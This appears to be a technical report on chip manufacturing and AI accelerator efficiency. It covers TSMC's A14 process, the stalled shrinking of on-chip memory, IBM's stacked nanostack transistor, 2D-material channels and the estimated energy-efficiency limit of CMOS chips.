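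TSMC also advertises a 50 percent gain in energy efficiency for A14 over N2P, equivalent to a third less power. That figure includes a new set of standard cells that lets designers use fast cells only where timing is critical and low-power cells everywhere else. Customers who redesign their chips do get the gain, but only part of it comes from the transistor.

A whole chip gains less density than its logic does. TSMC's standard example is a chip made of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals. Tom's Hardware lists A14 at 23 percent more density for logic but 20 percent for this mixture. If the mixture is measured by area and memory gains 28 percent, as TSMC says, the analogue circuits hardly shrink.

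A14 is on schedule so far. In July 2026 its transistors reached almost 90 percent of their target performance, and almost 90 percent of its 256-megabit test memories worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. Just over 50 percent of N2's test memories of the same type worked in April 2023, about two and a half years before production. But each test memory occupies only about 5 square millimetres. If defects occurred at random at the same rate on an accelerator the size of the H100, only about one chip in ten million would have none. Accelerators can tolerate some defects because designers include spare units, but TSMC still has to reduce defects a great deal by 2028.

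Two successors to A14 are due in 2029. A13 is the same design printed about 3 percent smaller in each direction, and A12 adds backside power. TSMC (2026) also plans N2U for 2028, which gives 2 nm customers a low-cost way to gain 3 to 4 percent in speed. The company expects the energy efficiency of logic for data-centre chips to rise 2.3-fold from N3P, an improved 3 nm process, to A12, but part of that gain again comes from better circuit design.

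### Why on-chip memory nearly stopped shrinking

Chips keep the data they need most often in static random-access memory (SRAM), close to the arithmetic units. Fetching data from separate memory chips takes far longer and uses much more energy. For decades SRAM shrank along with logic, but its density rose by only 6 percent from TSMC's 5 nm process to N3E and by 11 percent from N3E to N2, according to Hardwareluxx.

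Even these small gains came mostly from the circuits around the memory cells. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), TSMC disclosed that year that the cell in N3E had the same area as in its 5 nm process, 0.021 square micrometres. Published cell sizes for N2 differ. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* gives 0.021 square micrometres, and More Than Moore lists 0.0175. At N2's density of 38 megabits per square millimetre, cells of 0.021 would fill 80 percent of the memory block, up from about 73 percent in N3E. Cells of 0.0175 would fill 67 percent, so the surrounding circuits would have grown as a share of the block. The larger figure fits TSMC's explanation that it reduced those circuits.

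Nanosheet transistors leak less current, which allows longer columns of memory cells. All the cells in a column share a wire, the bitline, and when a chip reads one cell, leakage from the others obscures its signal. Because nanosheets have a better ratio of "on" to "off" current, TSMC could double the maximum load on a bitline. With longer columns, a memory needs fewer sets of read and write circuits.

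The cell is hard to shrink because reading and writing place conflicting demands on its transistors. Four of the six transistors form a loop of two inverters that holds the bit, and the other two, the access transistors, connect the loop to the bitlines. The access transistors must be weak enough not to flip the bit during a read, but strong enough to overpower the loop during a write. Designers balance the transistors' strengths, but random differences between tiny transistors upset that balance, and a chip may hold hundreds of millions of cells that all have to work. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of the design-software company Synopsys blames this variability for the stall.

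The analyst firm Futurum, in *Look Past IBM's 0.7nm Label*, blames the gap between n-type and p-type transistors. The two types use different gate metals and need insulation between them, so the gap barely shrinks from one node to the next. A memory cell arranges its transistors in the order n, p, n, p, which puts several of these gaps in a very small space. Both explanations are probably right, which limits what stacked transistors can achieve, because stacking removes the gap but not the random variation.

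Because of the stall, memory takes up a growing share of chip area. WikiChip Fuse estimated that on a chip of 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM, memory would take up 17.6 percent of the area on TSMC's 16 nm process, 22.5 percent at 5 nm and almost 30 percent at 3 nm. At N2's density, one gigabyte of SRAM needs about 210 square millimetres, a quarter of the largest chip that a standard EUV scanner can print.

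A14 may bring a partial recovery. TSMC puts the gain in memory density at 28 percent, to about 48 megabits per square millimetre, which would shrink that gigabyte to about 167 square millimetres. Semiconductor Engineering warns, however, that memory densities in finished products have in the past fallen short of the figures manufacturers published beforehand. TSMC also plans to stack separate layers of SRAM on A14 logic from 2029.

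### Putting one transistor on top of the other

Stacking an n-type transistor above a p-type one removes the gap between them from the chip's surface. Engineers call the result a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. IEEE Spectrum reported that Intel engineers halved the footprint of an inverter by stacking two nanosheet transistors. In 2024 imec built a working CFET whose lower transistor receives its power from the back of the wafer, according to All About Industries.

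Factories can stack one transistor on another in two ways. In the monolithic method, the factory grows the sheets for both transistors in a single stack on one wafer. The two transistors are easy to align, but any hot step that the upper one needs also heats the lower one. In the sequential method, the factory makes the lower transistor, bonds a new layer of silicon on top and makes the upper transistor in that layer. It can use different silicon for each, but the bonding layer adds capacitance and may contain defects.

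Smaller cells do not necessarily make faster circuits, because the sheets must be narrower to fit a shorter cell and so carry less current, while more parts sit close together and add capacitance. In a design study of monolithic CFETs, imec found that they would need several extra improvements to maintain their speed from node to node without a steep rise in power density. In the first generation, A7, those improvements are meant to let the CFET match the speed of an N2 nanosheet transistor.

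### What IBM built and what it projects

IBM's "nanostack" of June 2026 is a sequential CFET whose upper transistor sits slightly to one side of the lower one, so wires can reach each from above or below without going around the other. IBM calculates that this offset leaves room for up to 65 percent more gate width in a small cell than a directly aligned stack. The two transistors also use silicon cut along different crystal planes, because electrons move faster along one plane and the positive charge carriers in p-type transistors move faster along another.

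According to More Than Moore, IBM builds the p-type transistors on one wafer, bonds a thin layer of differently oriented silicon on top, and builds the n-type transistors in that layer. It then flips the stack over, removes the original wafer and wires the other side. Some other reports say IBM lines up and joins two wafers of finished transistors. More Than Moore's account fits the research paper better, since *NanoStack Transistor Architecture for CMOS 7A Node and Beyond* lists a heat-resistant gate for the bottom transistor among the main features, and that transistor needs such a gate only if more hot steps follow.

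That gate appears to be a real advance. In IBM's comparison, ordinary processing of the upper layer raised the lower transistor's threshold from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased the current leaking through its gate about a hundredfold. With the new gate, the threshold barely changed and the leakage was lower still.

IBM's announcement mixed measurements with calculations:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
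| A bonding layer under 30 nm thick, even to within 1.5 nm across a 300 mm wafer | Measured |
| A working inverter, with a swing of 68 to 70 millivolts | Measured |
| A contact that joins the upper and lower gates in a memory cell | Built |
| Nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip | Calculated |
| 50 percent more performance or 70 percent less energy than IBM's 2 nm chip | Projected |
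| Memory cells 40 percent shorter | Calculated from layouts |
| Production in about five years | IBM's expectation |

IBM has shown that the structure works and can switch in an inverter, but an inverter has only two transistors, far from the billions in a processor. IBM's density figure is also generous. It works out to 666 million transistors per square millimetre on a chip of about 150 square millimetres, IBM's definition of a fingernail. The usual industry formula, which uses the dimensions of standard logic cells, gives 382 to 548 million, or 57 to 82 billion on the same chip. Memory also falls short of IBM's figure, since the smallest cell in its study fits six transistors into 0.011 square micrometres, or 545 million per square millimetre. Even so, 382 million is 1.6 times the 236 million of TSMC's N2.

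More Than Moore expects IBM's memory cell to reach about 55 to 59 megabits per square millimetre in practice. That is about 50 percent denser than N2, but only 14 to 23 percent denser than what TSMC promises for A14, which is due three years earlier.

The performance projection deserves more caution. ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology* (2026) notes that IBM compares nanostack with first-generation nanosheets, though in 2031 it would compete with the third or fourth generation. If IBM's 2 nm process is about as good as N2, nanostack would use 57 percent less power than A14, compared with 70 percent less than first-generation nanosheets. IBM's projection is also far more optimistic than imec's study, in which the goal was only to keep the first stacked generation as fast as N2. IBM's wider sheets and better-oriented silicon may explain some of the difference,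 but nobody has yet measured a large circuit built with either design.

IBM Research also estimates that an AI accelerator made with nanostack could perform six times as many operations per second as today's popular ones. The transistor projections alone do not account for a factor of six. Today's accelerators use 3 nm to 5 nm processes, so part of the gain would come from moving to 2 nm, which chipmakers can do without stacking transistors.

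### Heat, yield and cost

Stacking doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre, so critics' most common objection is heat. IBM's headline figures are for a circuit that either uses 70 percent less energy or runs 50 percent faster at the same power. In half the area, the first option gives off about 40 percent less heat per unit of area and the second gives off twice as much.

With twice as many circuits on the chip, power density stays constant if each circuit uses about half as much power. Interpolating between IBM's two figures suggests that such a circuit would run about 18 percent faster than its 2 nm equivalent, so total throughput would rise about 2.4-fold at the same power. If IBM's projections hold, this is a better guide to what an accelerator could gain than either headline figure.

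The bonding layer conducts heat poorly, but it is very thin. If it is 30 nm of silicon dioxide and one watt flows through each square millimetre, about what an H100 produces, it raises the temperature by only about 0.02 degrees. Overheating is more likely in hot spots around busy transistors, which no longer have thick silicon beneath them to spread the heat. IBM accepts that stacking shifts the main problems from electrical to thermal and mechanical. IBM Research's list of what nanostack still needs includes a bonding layer that conducts heat better, new inspection methods, and design software that can handle stacked transistors.

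Yield is the second objection. Tom's Hardware's *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* notes that any defect at the bond can ruin the stack. The yields of the two layers also multiply, so if 80 percent of chips have a good lower layer and 80 percent a good upper one, only 64 percent work. IBM said its bonding tests showed no defects or distortion. It has not yet tried testing the lower transistors before building on top of them.

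IBM has said nothing about cost. Each finished nanostack wafer needs two rounds of transistor manufacturing as well as bonding and thinning, and the transistors get cheaper only if the wafer's cost rises by a smaller percentage than density does. TSMC's first 3 nm process raised density by about 56 percent and wafer cost by about 35 percent, which SemiAnalysis called the weakest improvement in cost per transistor of any major process in more than 50 years. Nanostack increases density by more, but it also adds many more steps.

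IBM no longer makes chips in volume, and it declined to name a partner for nanostack. Its most likely partner is Rapidus, a Japanese company that licensed IBM's 2 nm technology and plans mass production around 2027. There is a precedent for moving from laboratory to factory within five years: IBM showed its 2 nm chip in 2021, and TSMC started volume production of its own comparable process in 2025. TSMC, however, already had a working production line and customers waiting. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Quartz (2026) that IBM's result "basically puts another 10 or 15 years on the road map". That seems fair for stacked transistors in general, which Intel, Samsung, TSMC and imec are all developing, but it is too early to say that factories will use IBM's version.

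### Channels a few atoms thick

Stacking does not shorten the gate, because a shorter gate would need thinner silicon sheets, and surface scattering makes very thin silicon conduct badly. Two-dimensional (2D) materials such as molybdenum disulphide avoid this scattering because they form flat layers three atoms thick, about 0.7 nm, with naturally smooth surfaces.

Thinner channels allow shorter gates. The rule of thumb that gives a minimum gate length of about 14 nm for a silicon channel 5 nm thick would give only about 5 nm for a channel 0.7 nm thick with otherwise similar properties.

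Researchers had made good 2D transistors, but mostly on small samples or with large contacts, because a small contact to such a thin film has a high resistance. The devices they made on the 300 mm wafers used in factories were fairly large. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type transistors with molybdenum disulphide channels and p-type ones with tungsten disulphide or tungsten diselenide channels, both on the same 300 mm wafer. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026) reports a gate pitch of 50 nm and channels as short as 28 nm, which the group printed with a single EUV exposure.

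The group reversed the usual order and made the contacts first, by cutting trenches and filling them with tungsten. It then laid the 2D film on top and added a gate that overlaps the contacts. The delicate film is therefore not exposed to the steps that make the contacts. Both types of transistor switched off at zero gate voltage, as logic requires. The p-type transistors, long the weak point of 2D materials, used tungsten diselenide and performed almost as well as the best laboratory devices.

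The new transistors have a 50 nm pitch, about the same as today's silicon ones, and their 28 nm channels are more than twice as long as silicon gates. The experiment shows that factory tools can make 2D transistors at a useful spacing, but it does not test them with gates shorter than silicon allows, the advantage that makes 2D materials attractive.

The group also reports that 94 percent of the transistors worked, counting a transistor as working if its highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest. This is a sensible test of a switch, but a transistor could pass it while carrying too little current for a fast circuit. A yield of 94 percent is high for a research process but very low for a chip. If each of the roughly 368 transistors in a 4-bit multiplier had a 94 percent chance of working, only about one multiplier in eight billion would have no faulty transistor. Min Cao, TSMC's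 technology chief, said the work was meant to reduce the risks of moving such materials from laboratory to factory.

Imec's roadmap puts 2D channels after several generations of stacked silicon, so they are unlikely to replace silicon in the main transistors before the late 2030s. They might appear sooner among the wires above a silicon chip or on the back of the wafer, where good silicon is hard to grow, because 2D transistors can be made after the silicon transistors are finished.

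## The energy-efficiency limit of today's kind of chip

Nanosheets, backside power and stacked transistors each cut the energy of a calculation by a modest percentage. The CMOS efficiency limit is an estimate of how efficient chips can become if they keep working broadly as they do now, with digital circuits that move electric charge and turn its energy into heat. Ho and colleagues estimate this limit at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of an H100, and aim for accuracy within a factor of ten. Their calculation can be redone by hand, so it is easy to see which assumptions the result depends on.

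### What one operation has to cost

In their model, the energy of one 4-bit operation has two parts:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy released as heat each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation. Each switching transistor drives a wire, so N is also the number of wires the operation charges. C is the capacitance per unit length of wire, L is the length of each wire, and V is the supply voltage.

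Ho and colleagues leave out smaller losses, such as the brief current that flows straight from supply to ground while a gate is switching, which they think adds at most 50 percent. They also leave out leakage. At the lowest leakage the group considers possible for fins, 80 billion transistors would waste 4 to 24 microwatts at 0.1 volts. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second at 10¹⁶ operations per joule uses 10 milliwatts for the calculations, at least 400 times as much. With today's fin leakage, the transistors would still waste only about a milliwatt.

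This argument is weakest at the lowest voltages. A transistor that runs on 0.1 volts must have a threshold below 0.1 volts, and even with an ideal subthreshold swing, the gate can cut the current by a factor of only about 46. Ho and colleagues accept that leakage is negligible only if the supply voltage is high enough.

They give each input a range instead of a single value:

| Input | Range | Geometric midpoint | Where the ends come from |
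|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | Published minimums for irreversible switching |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 | A lean multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active; a design with ten times the overhead and little idle |
| C, wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| L, wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 nm or 38 nm |
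| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V | Just below the lowest-energy voltage; the 2022 industry roadmap |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends. It is the natural middle when the range spans several factors of ten.

The upper end of N comes from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a 16-bit multiplier needs, so the group allows for a tenfold overhead.

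The factor of five in L also comes from the H100. If all 700 watts went into charging wires at 1 volt, and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each switching transistor would drive about 240 nm of wire, or five times the gate pitch. The real voltage is nearer 0.7 volts, which would double the length, but wires use only part of the power, so the two simplifications roughly cancel.

### From the midpoints to the published figure

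At the midpoints, switching uses 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Each wire has a capacitance of about 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads, so charging 300 of them at 0.24 volts takes about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FP4 operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

The published figure is half that because Ho and colleagues drew each input at random from its range many times, calculated the efficiency each time and took the geometric mean, rather than using the midpoints. When two energies are added, the larger one dominates the total, so a high draw raises the total by more than a low draw lowers it. Suppose two energies have the same midpoint, and each is equally likely to be ten times that midpoint or a tenth of it. Measured in midpoints, the total is then 20, 10.1, 10.1 or 0.2, with a geometric mean of about 4.5, whereas adding the two midpoints gives 2.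 The simulation also allows for unknown correlations between the inputs, which widens the spread a little.

If a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, as the group's rule has it, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule correspond to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation and from about 8-fold to 5,000-fold within two.

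The paper's range for wires alone does not match its own inputs. The printed range is 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but the formula and the ranges above give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The printed numbers follow if the voltage is not squared. This error probably did not affect the main result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a rough recalculation with independent inputs gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ with the voltage squared and about half that without.

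Later papers have used the estimate in ways it does not support. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it for an energy floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for FP4 and 3.4 for FP16, and 100 is closer to what an FP16 operation uses today. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies the limit by 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off in a year, which caps humanity's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. That cap applies to 4-bit arithmetic, and by the same square rule it would be 16 times lower for FP16.

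### How much depends on the voltage and the transistor

The supply voltage is the input most likely to prove too optimistic. If it stays at 0.6 volts, the energy of charging wires rises sixfold, from 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the chip can do only 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 3.6 times fewer than at the midpoints of the input ranges. Raising the bottom of the voltage range from 0.1 to 0.2 volts, where leakage starts to outweigh the savings from lower voltage, reduces operations per joule by about a third.

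Other inputs are also generous. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold drop in wire capacitance, but they write that better insulators are unlikely to reduce it by more than a factor of four. They add that it stayed the same from 2007 to 2022 and that the roadmap expects no change for another 15 years. The low end for wire length assumes a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, about a fifth of the shortest practical length of a silicon gate alone.

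The switching energy is even further from present practice. IBM's 2021 nanosheet transistor has a gate 12 nm long over a total channel width of 270 nm. With an insulator equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide, the gate has a capacitance of about 0.11 femtofarads, so a full switching cycle at 0.7 volts uses about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, 55 times the top of the range for Q. The thermal minimum on which Ho and colleagues base Q is physically sound, and *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a similar value for reliable logic, 100 kT or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. But a transistor could approach that minimum only with a much smaller gate and a much lower voltage.

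The table replaces the optimistic inputs one at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below. The last column compares the result with the H100's 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, a figure converted by the square rule.

| Assumption added | FP4 operations per joule | Multiple of the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their midpoints | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 410 |
| Voltage stays at 0.6 V | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 115 |
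| Gate pitch stops at 38 nm | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 33 |
| Wire capacitance stays at 2 pF/cm | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 11 |
| Transistors stay as large as IBM's of 2021 | 6 × 10¹³ | 3 |

The last row is close to what engineers have measured. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, describes a 5 nm test chip from the company that reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its input numbers were zeros. It did so at 0.46 volts, probably at its slowest clock speed of 152 megahertz. At that speed, matching the 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second of NVIDIA's newest accelerator would take about 17,000 square millimetres of such circuits, the area of about twenty of the largest chips that a standard EUV scanner can print. The test chip also had no external memory to power.

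If these less generous inputs are right, most of the factor of 200 depends on smaller, lower-voltage transistors that no industry roadmap includes. The estimate could also be too low, since N is uncertain in both directions. Both terms are proportional to N, so a design that switched only 30 transistors per operation would raise every row tenfold. Formats below 4 bits would also allow more operations per joule than any figure in the table, but by raising the limit rather than bringing chips closer to it.

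### Where the newest accelerators stand

NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, which entered production in 2026, at 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 and 4 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second without sparsity. The company first listed the GPU's power as 1.8 kilowatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which relied on an unofficial source, NVIDIA has since raised it to 2.3 kilowatts. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announces a chip that performs more than 10 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second within 750 watts.

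| Accelerator | Format | Operations per joule | FP4 equivalent (square rule) | Room to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| Rubin (2026) | FP16 | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.8 to 3.6 × 10¹³ | 130- to 170-fold |
| Rubin (2026) | FP4 | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | the same | 240- to 310-fold |
| Maia 200 | FP4 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | the same | 350-fold |

So between 2.1 and 2.5 orders of magnitude remain, about as much as Ho and colleagues calculated for the H100. The two rows for Rubin differ because real chips do not follow the square rule. Going from FP16 to FP4 multiplies Rubin's speed by about 9, not the 16 that the rule predicts. Moving a 4-bit number still takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one, even if multiplying it takes a sixteenth.

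Rubin performs only 20 to 60 percent more FP16 operations per joule than the H100 did four years earlier. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) also finds that Rubin's peak efficiency per chip is not strictly higher than the previous generation's, because its power rose along with its speed. It attributes most of the improvement to faster memory and links between chips. In FP8, where NVIDIA has concentrated its circuits, Rubin performs 2.7 to 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the H100, a gain of about 30 percent a year. Google says its newest TPUs double the performance per watt of its previous generation, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

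These are all peak figures. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how far real use can fall short of them by running Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on NVIDIA's B300, an upgraded B200. Each token needed 3.6 billion multiply-adds. To find the least energy this arithmetic could take, they laid out a standard FP8 circuit at the 5 nm class and simulated it gate by gate. It used 246 femtojoules per multiply-add, or 0.89 millijoules per token.

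The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when it served one user and 347 when it served sixteen, which is 1,120 and 391 times the energy needed for the arithmetic. The two researchers blame the fixed overhead of the software that launches each step, which takes more than a millisecond per token, and the gigabytes of data that the chip fetches from external memory at each step. They estimate that carefully tuned software would halve the gap. A small model serving a few users is close to the worst case for a GPU. Both researchers work for Exstill, a start-up that is designing a competing chip.

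Their figure for the arithmetic alone is more useful for judging the limit. The 5 nm circuit uses 246 femtojoules per multiply-add, or 123 per FP8 operation. Rubin, made on a newer process, uses between 100 and 130 per operation at its peak rate, so a modern accelerator running at its peak seems to have little overhead left to remove. At Ho and colleagues' limit, an FP8 operation would use about 0.85 femtojoules, 145 times less than the 5 nm circuit. Better chip design can bring efficiency in real use closer to the peak, but most of the gap between the peak and the limit comes from the energy used by the multiplier's transistors and wires.

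### Sixteen years or twenty nodes

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of the best accelerators had doubled about every two years. At 40 percent a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, so chips improving from the H100 of 2022 would reach the limit in about 2038. Ho and colleagues cite a slower trend for GPUs in FP32, a doubling every 2.7 years, which moves the date to about 2043.

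New manufacturing processes alone would take about 40 to 60 years to raise efficiency by a factor of 207, if every step gained as much as TSMC's step from N2P to A14. That step saves 23 percent of the power at the same speed, which raises efficiency by a factor of 1.3. Reaching 207 would take about 20 such steps, and a new node arrives every two to three years. Chipmakers have planned far fewer than 20 more nodes. Imec's roadmap has five steps after the 2 nm generation, ending in 2038. At 1.3 each, they would multiply efficiency by 3.7.

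The two answers differ because most of the recent progress did not come from manufacturing. Dally's 2023 talk divided a thousandfold rise in the inference speed of NVIDIA's chips over ten years into four causes:

| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (FP32 to 8 bits) | 16-fold |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5-fold |
| Better manufacturing (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5-fold |
| Sparsity | 2-fold |

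In a June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) at the National University of Singapore, Dally extended the period to twelve years and the gain to 5,000-fold. He now attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, and 2 to joining two chips and counting them as one GPU. These are gains in speed per chip, and chips now use more power, but Dally measured the share due to manufacturing as performance per watt. A factor of 3 in twelve years is less than 10 percent a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 58 years, which agrees with the estimate from node steps.

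Further improvements to instructions can save little energy. On a 45 nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands used about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by the single multiply-add it specified. NVIDIA's engineers then made single instructions do more, first four multiply-adds and later the multiplication of two small matrices, which is 128 operations at once. The 2016 and 2017 generations both used 16 nm processes, yet peak speed rose sixfold between them, from 21 to 125 trillion operations per second, largely because of the matrix instruction. The overhead is now about 11 percent of the energy used for arithmetic, so eliminating it would save no more than a tenth of the total.

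Shorter formats do not bring chips closer to the limit when both sides of the comparison use FP4, and the factor of 207 already credits the H100 with a switch from FP16. To the extent that shorter formats produced the 40 percent yearly gain, reaching the limit will take longer than the estimated 16 years unless designers find other savings as large as the ones they have used up. Dally expects formats to go well below 4 bits and thinks there is still "room for a bunch of doublings", though he says the easy ones are gone. He also expects smaller and smaller gains from new manufacturing processes.

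### The assumptions behind the limit

Ho and colleagues' estimate applies only to chips that share five features with today's. A chip that lacks even one of them could exceed the limit.

| Feature | What could replace it | Best evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching turns its energy into heat | Reversible logic | A test chip that saves about 30 percent |
| Logic is digital | Analogue arithmetic inside memory | Small test circuits |
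| Electric charge represents the bits | Light or magnetism | Prototypes without a proven system-level gain |
| Memory is separate from logic | Arithmetic inside memory, or memory stacked on logic | About 4-fold in hardware tests |
| No engineered nanomaterials | Channels a few atoms thick, nanotube wires | Laboratory transistors no smaller than silicon ones |

Reversible logic could in theory improve efficiency the most, but it has so far improved it the least. New materials would help chips reach the limit more than exceed it. The optimistic, lower end of the range for wire length assumes gates 0.5 nm long, which silicon does not allow, so it already depends on something like a 2D channel. Nanotube wires would mainly lower resistance, which affects speed, whereas the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance.

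### Arithmetic inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip multiplies numbers where it stores them. Each cell in a grid stores one neural-network weight as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance. The currents in each column add up on their own, so the chip multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step without moving the weights.

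The rest of the computer is digital, so converters must turn numbers into voltages and the summed currents back into numbers. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) lists this conversion as the largest use of energy in such designs, and differences between cells as the main limit on their precision. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers needs 24 bits. A converter that precise would use far too much energy, because each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy use of a converter limited by thermal noise. Designers therefore accept rounding errors, which neural networks tolerate up to a point.

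*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) compares an analogue in-memory circuit with a digital multiplier, both made on 28 nm processes and running at 0.8 volts. The in-memory circuit reached the equivalent of 127.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and the digital one 5.1 trillion, a 25-fold advantage. The in-memory figure is the 8,161 trillion one-bit operations per joule reported by the circuit's designers, divided by the 64 one-bit products in an 8-bit multiplication. If they measured it with fewer bits, the true 8-bit figure would be lower, because analogue accuracy takes more energy than this conversion assumes. The digital multiplier dates from 2018. The in-memory circuit has a 16-fold advantage over Manohararajah and Thangarasa's 5 nm circuit, which performs 8.1 trillion FP8 operations per joule, even though the in-memory circuit uses a much older process.

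Precision affects these figures more than any other choice. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) lists five in-memory circuits that other groups have built and measured, with efficiencies from 1.2 to 259 trillion operations per joule. In simulation, the paper's own design reaches 1,023 trillion with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but only 8.4 trillion, about 120 times less, with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs.

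These circuits are also only blocks of a chip. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) describes one such block, and its title gives the efficiency in trillions of operations per joule. The paper cites a complete in-memory processor on the same 65 nm process that reached 2.9 to 35.8 trillion. It also cites an all-digital in-memory block that reached 89 trillion at 22 nm, so some of the benefit comes from not moving the weights, which does not require analogue arithmetic.

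Such chips are poorly suited to language models. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), analogue arrays work best when the weights stay fixed, while training changes them constantly and is more sensitive to errors. Even after training, not all of a model's multiplications use fixed weights. The attention step compares each new token with stored data about all the earlier ones, and this data differs for every conversation. In Qwen3-1.7B with a context of 16,000 tokens, attention accounts for 1.88 billion of the 3.6 billion multiply-adds per token. An array that handled the fixed weights using no energy would therefore save less than half of the arithmetic energy. It would save more in data movement, since the weights would no longer have to be moved from memory.

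Princeton's Naveen Verma has developed an analogue in-memory chip that, according to Princeton Engineering's *The next AI frontier?*, promises ten times the energy efficiency and ten times the computing power per square millimetre of today's best chips. These figures are not measurements. The US defence research agency DARPA has committed $18.2 million to find out whether the technology can power AI in laptops, phones and vehicles.

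### Computing with light and magnetism

Light can travel through a chip without charging any wires, and crossing beams can do the multiplications and additions of a matrix product. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), a review, reports prototypes that performed 3.8 trillion operations per second, about a 260th of an H100's throughput in FP16, and others that used less than a femtojoule per operation. The energy figure looks as good as the CMOS limit, but the review warns that many demonstrations simplify or omit the memory, the control circuits and the conversion between light and electronics. It concludes that nobody yet knows when, or how, optical computing will give a whole system a lasting advantage.

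Size is a harder obstacle because it comes from the wavelength of the light. The infrared light that optical chips typically use has a wavelength of about 450 nm inside silicon, nine times the gate pitch of a current transistor. Optical processors usually take up about 100 times the area of analogue electronic processors handling matrices of the same size, according to *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (2026). The paper describes an optical processor shrunk to 21 by 45 micrometres that could recognise handwritten digits in 64-pixel images. The same area holds about 200,000 transistors on TSMC's N2 process. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) aims to give optimistic but realistic estimates for three common optical designs. It also traces several of their limits to the physics of optics and explores hybrids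 with in-memory electronics.

Magnetic memory cells keep their contents without power, so they could serve as both working memory and long-term storage. Perkowitz reports in *The physics of novel computation* that a group led by Shahar Kvatinsky showed in 2026 that small magnetic memories can perform logic operations on the data they hold. Magnetic memory can't yet compete with ordinary memory in general use, and noise is still a problem. Perkowitz judges that most such alternatives to CMOS are at the proof-of-principle or pre-commercial stage and may never be widely used, partly because the industry has invested so much in CMOS. Dally, whose company has an obvious interest in the matter, also thinks computing without silicon is not yet competitive.

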